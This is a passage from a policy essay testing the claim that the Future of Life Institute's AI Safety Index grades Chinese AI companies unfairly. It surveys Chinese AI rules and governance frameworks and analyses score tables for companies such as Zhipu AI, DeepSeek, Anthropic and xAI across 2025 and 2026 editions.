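| National rules | Measures on generative AI (2023) and on labeling (2025) | Binding | Not explicitly covered |
| Local regulations | Shenzhen's AI regulation (2022) | Binding locally | Advance assessment of high-risk uses, without naming the risks |
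| Recommended standards | Security requirements for generative AI (2025) | Voluntary, but regulators refer to them | Not explicitly covered |
| Drafts | Shanghai standard for testing multimodal models | None yet | Lists weapons, deception and self-replication, but details tests only for cyberattacks |
| Policy guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework | None | Covers weapons and loss of control |

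According to the Future of Life Institute, a company that breaks the binding rules risks fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, removal from app stores and the loss of its license. Companies must keep records of where their training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. Regulators may also run their own tests during the security assessment.

Companies prepare for that assessment with the recommended standard on generative AI. The standard is voluntary, but companies have to follow it in practice because regulators use it to judge whether they have met their binding duties. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute described a draft that listed 29 security risks in five groups. A version from February 2024 had mentioned frontier risks (the severe dangers of the most advanced models), but the later draft did not.

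The objection is weakest on frontier risks. In both December 2025 and July 2026, FLI found no binding national rule that explicitly addressed these risks or set out how to assess them. Shenzhen's regulation comes closest among the local rules, but it doesn't apply to Zhipu AI's models, registered in Beijing, or DeepSeek's, registered in Zhejiang. A company could therefore pass every test its regulator requires without anyone checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, with an exemption for business services, so they do little about a copy of an open-weight model that someone downloads and runs abroad.

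Chinese officials have dealt with these risks mostly through guidance, above all the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee known as TC260 has published every year since 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, recommends that developers regularly test for loss of control and that safeguards keep AI from helping with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in this version a growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the US think tank that published their article, Alibaba and Huawei helped develop Version 2.0, which may become a foundation for later policy.

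National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on September 14, 2026, two months after the latest edition of the Index. Its preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that AI development could outrun human foresight and control. The framework includes safety guidelines for developers and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, guided the work. That gives the framework some weight, but it is still guidance, and its stated aim is to build consensus on good practice.

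The regulator seems to prefer this approach. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes a regulator that is in no rush to make new binding law after its rules on generative AI and that keeps its influence through the yearly frameworks. The regulator has since added binding rules on labeling and on chatbots that imitate people. The labeling requirements and new rules for particular sectors also led to stricter enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). None of these rules deals with weapons or loss of control.

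FLI's finding that no binding national rule covers frontier risks appears to hold for now. The industry pledge that Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both signed doesn't alter this, because it has no legal force. That could change, as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* reported in July 2026 that China intends to speed up AI legislation.

### FLI's remedy

The July 2025 grading sheets contained short notes on Chinese rules. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replaced them with a structured regulatory summary, which FLI said was meant to "reduce systematic bias in grading." The summary explains the five kinds of rule and how each affects companies, then lists the relevant rules in each domain. Yi Zeng, who sits on a Chinese national committee on AI governance, joined the review panel for the same edition.

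FLI did not tell reviewers how much weight to give the rules. It said it was unclear whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary commitments, which are common in the US, or to follow government drafts and standards not yet in force, which are common in China. It also suggested that Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments partly because their government expects different things of them.

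The reviewers gave credit for Chinese law on labeling and for mandatory incident reporting, which they said made Chinese companies more transparent. FLI concluded that these companies had "stronger baseline accountability" than their Western counterparts on some indicators.

But reviewers can't learn from a summary of the law how a company did in its security assessment, or whether it did more than the minimum. The summary also doesn't help FLI's staff find evidence in Chinese. Both problems remained when FLI dropped the paragraph on Western bias from its list of limitations in December 2025.

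The legal contrast between the two countries has also narrowed. By July 2026, FLI's sheets cited laws in California, New York and Illinois, some in force and others about to be, that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. Some of the disclosure for which American companies get credit is therefore now required by law, as labeling is in China.

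### Testing the objection against the scores

If the emphasis on self-governance and disclosure caused the two Fs in July 2025, removing the Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing domains should raise both companies' scores. In fact it lowers them. The averages below come from the domain scores published by the Future of Life Institute:

| Company | Overall score, July 2025 | Without the two domains | Current Harms only |
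|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.11 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.97 | 3.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 1.64 | 2.50 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.81 | 1.50 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.65 |
| Zhipu AI | 0.62 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Better scores in those two domains would have helped both companies only to a limited extent. If both had matched Anthropic's 3.7 in each domain, Zhipu AI would have scored 1.46 overall and DeepSeek 1.38. Both would have received a D+ and finished ahead of xAI and Meta but behind Google DeepMind.

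Critics can fairly reply that this test still includes two other domains that depend on disclosure. A company gets little credit in Safety Frameworks without a published framework, or in Risk Assessment without published tests. FLI's own press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), attributed the gap between the top three companies and the rest partly to "limited disclosure."

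Current Harms depends least on disclosure, because outsiders can run safety benchmarks on a model whether or not its developer publishes anything. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek still had the two lowest scores in that domain in July 2025. But a year later, Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- in Current Harms, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Risk Assessment, the two Chinese companies got Fs while the two American companies got C+s.

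That contrast is the best evidence for the objection in the Index's own results, because one would expect it if Chinese companies did more about safety than they published. But it could also have other explanations. Current Harms includes labeling, which Chinese law requires, and reviewers criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits about deaths linked to chatbots. A model can also do well on everyday safety tests when nobody has checked it for dangerous capabilities. And the contrast doesn't support the objection in the case of DeepSeek, which got a D- in Current Harms.

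Individual indicators can also matter, at least near a grade boundary. In July 2025, G7 reporting was one of six indicators in Information Sharing. If reviewers had weighted all six equally, an A instead of a zero on it would have added 0.11 to a company's overall score, just enough to lift Zhipu AI to a D-. The real effect was probably smaller, because reviewers seem to have already made some allowance for companies outside the G7. They singled out only Meta and xAI for not reporting, on the grounds that both are based in G7 countries.

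The scores before and after FLI's remedy offer another test:

| Company | July to December 2025 | December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +0.65 | −0.55 |
| Zhipu AI | +0.50 | −0.24 |
| Google DeepMind | +0.32 | −0.07 |
| OpenAI | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Meta | +0.04 | +0.22 |
| Anthropic | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| xAI | −0.06 | −0.52 |

The two Chinese companies' scores rose by an average of 0.58 points in December 2025, compared with 0.11 for the other five. If the remedy caused the whole difference, the earlier bias had lowered their scores by about half a grade point. Adding that to their July 2025 scores would give Zhipu AI a D and DeepSeek a D-, both still more than 1.5 points behind Anthropic. But the indicators and the panel also changed in the December edition, and both companies had disclosed more, so the remedy probably accounts for only part of the rise.

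Safety Frameworks scores are easier to compare across the two editions, because the four indicators stayed the same. DeepSeek had no published framework in either edition, yet its score rose from 0 to 0.55. Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework either, also got 0.55. Some reviewers probably gave both companies credit for China's national standards on risk management, though the new reviewers may have been more lenient. Either way, the increase added only 0.09 to DeepSeek's overall score.

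In July 2026 both companies' scores fell, although FLI had kept and expanded the regulatory summary. Explaining Chinese law to reviewers is therefore not enough to keep a company's grade up. The summary may still have helped earlier, since the panel had changed again and FLI was grading new models. xAI's score fell almost as much as DeepSeek's, so a drop of that size doesn't need an explanation specific to China.

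### "Complete passivity"

The panel's sharpest reply to the objection came in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute told Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud that deferring entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" as a strategy for the existential risks of highly advanced AI. It also said that each company's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership on safety. If that is right, Chinese law raised these companies' grades, which is the opposite of what the objection implies.

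The remark is somewhat unfair to Zhipu AI. In December 2025, FLI had listed the company's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as a step forward. A company can accept orders in a crisis and also have its own plan for avoiding one, so the two judgments are compatible, but together they are confusing. The evidence for the remark is also thin in DeepSeek's case, since FLI may have interpreted the company's silence as a policy of deference.

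The underlying disagreement is about what a grade should measure. A company that obeys demanding rules deserves a good deal of credit if the grade measures how responsibly it behaves given what its government asks of it. If the grade instead measures how well the public is protected from a dangerous model, it matters more whether anyone has tested the model and can act on the results. FLI's absolute scale is closer to the second view, which makes more sense for models that people all over the world can download.

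On that view, companies can reasonably defer to the government on issues it already regulates. China has rules on labeling and incident reporting, but it does not yet require companies to test whether their models could help with weapons or lead to a loss of control. A company that waits for instructions on these risks may therefore do nothing about them. Zhipu AI has less of an excuse than DeepSeek because it made safety commitments in Seoul.

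The other failing grades in July 2026 also count against the idea that the index simply reflects Western bias. xAI, an American company, got an F with 0.65, below both Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud. Mistral came last with 0.33, although it is based in the European Union, which FLI calls a leader in AI safety regulation. Like DeepSeek, Mistral had no published safety framework and had not answered the survey.
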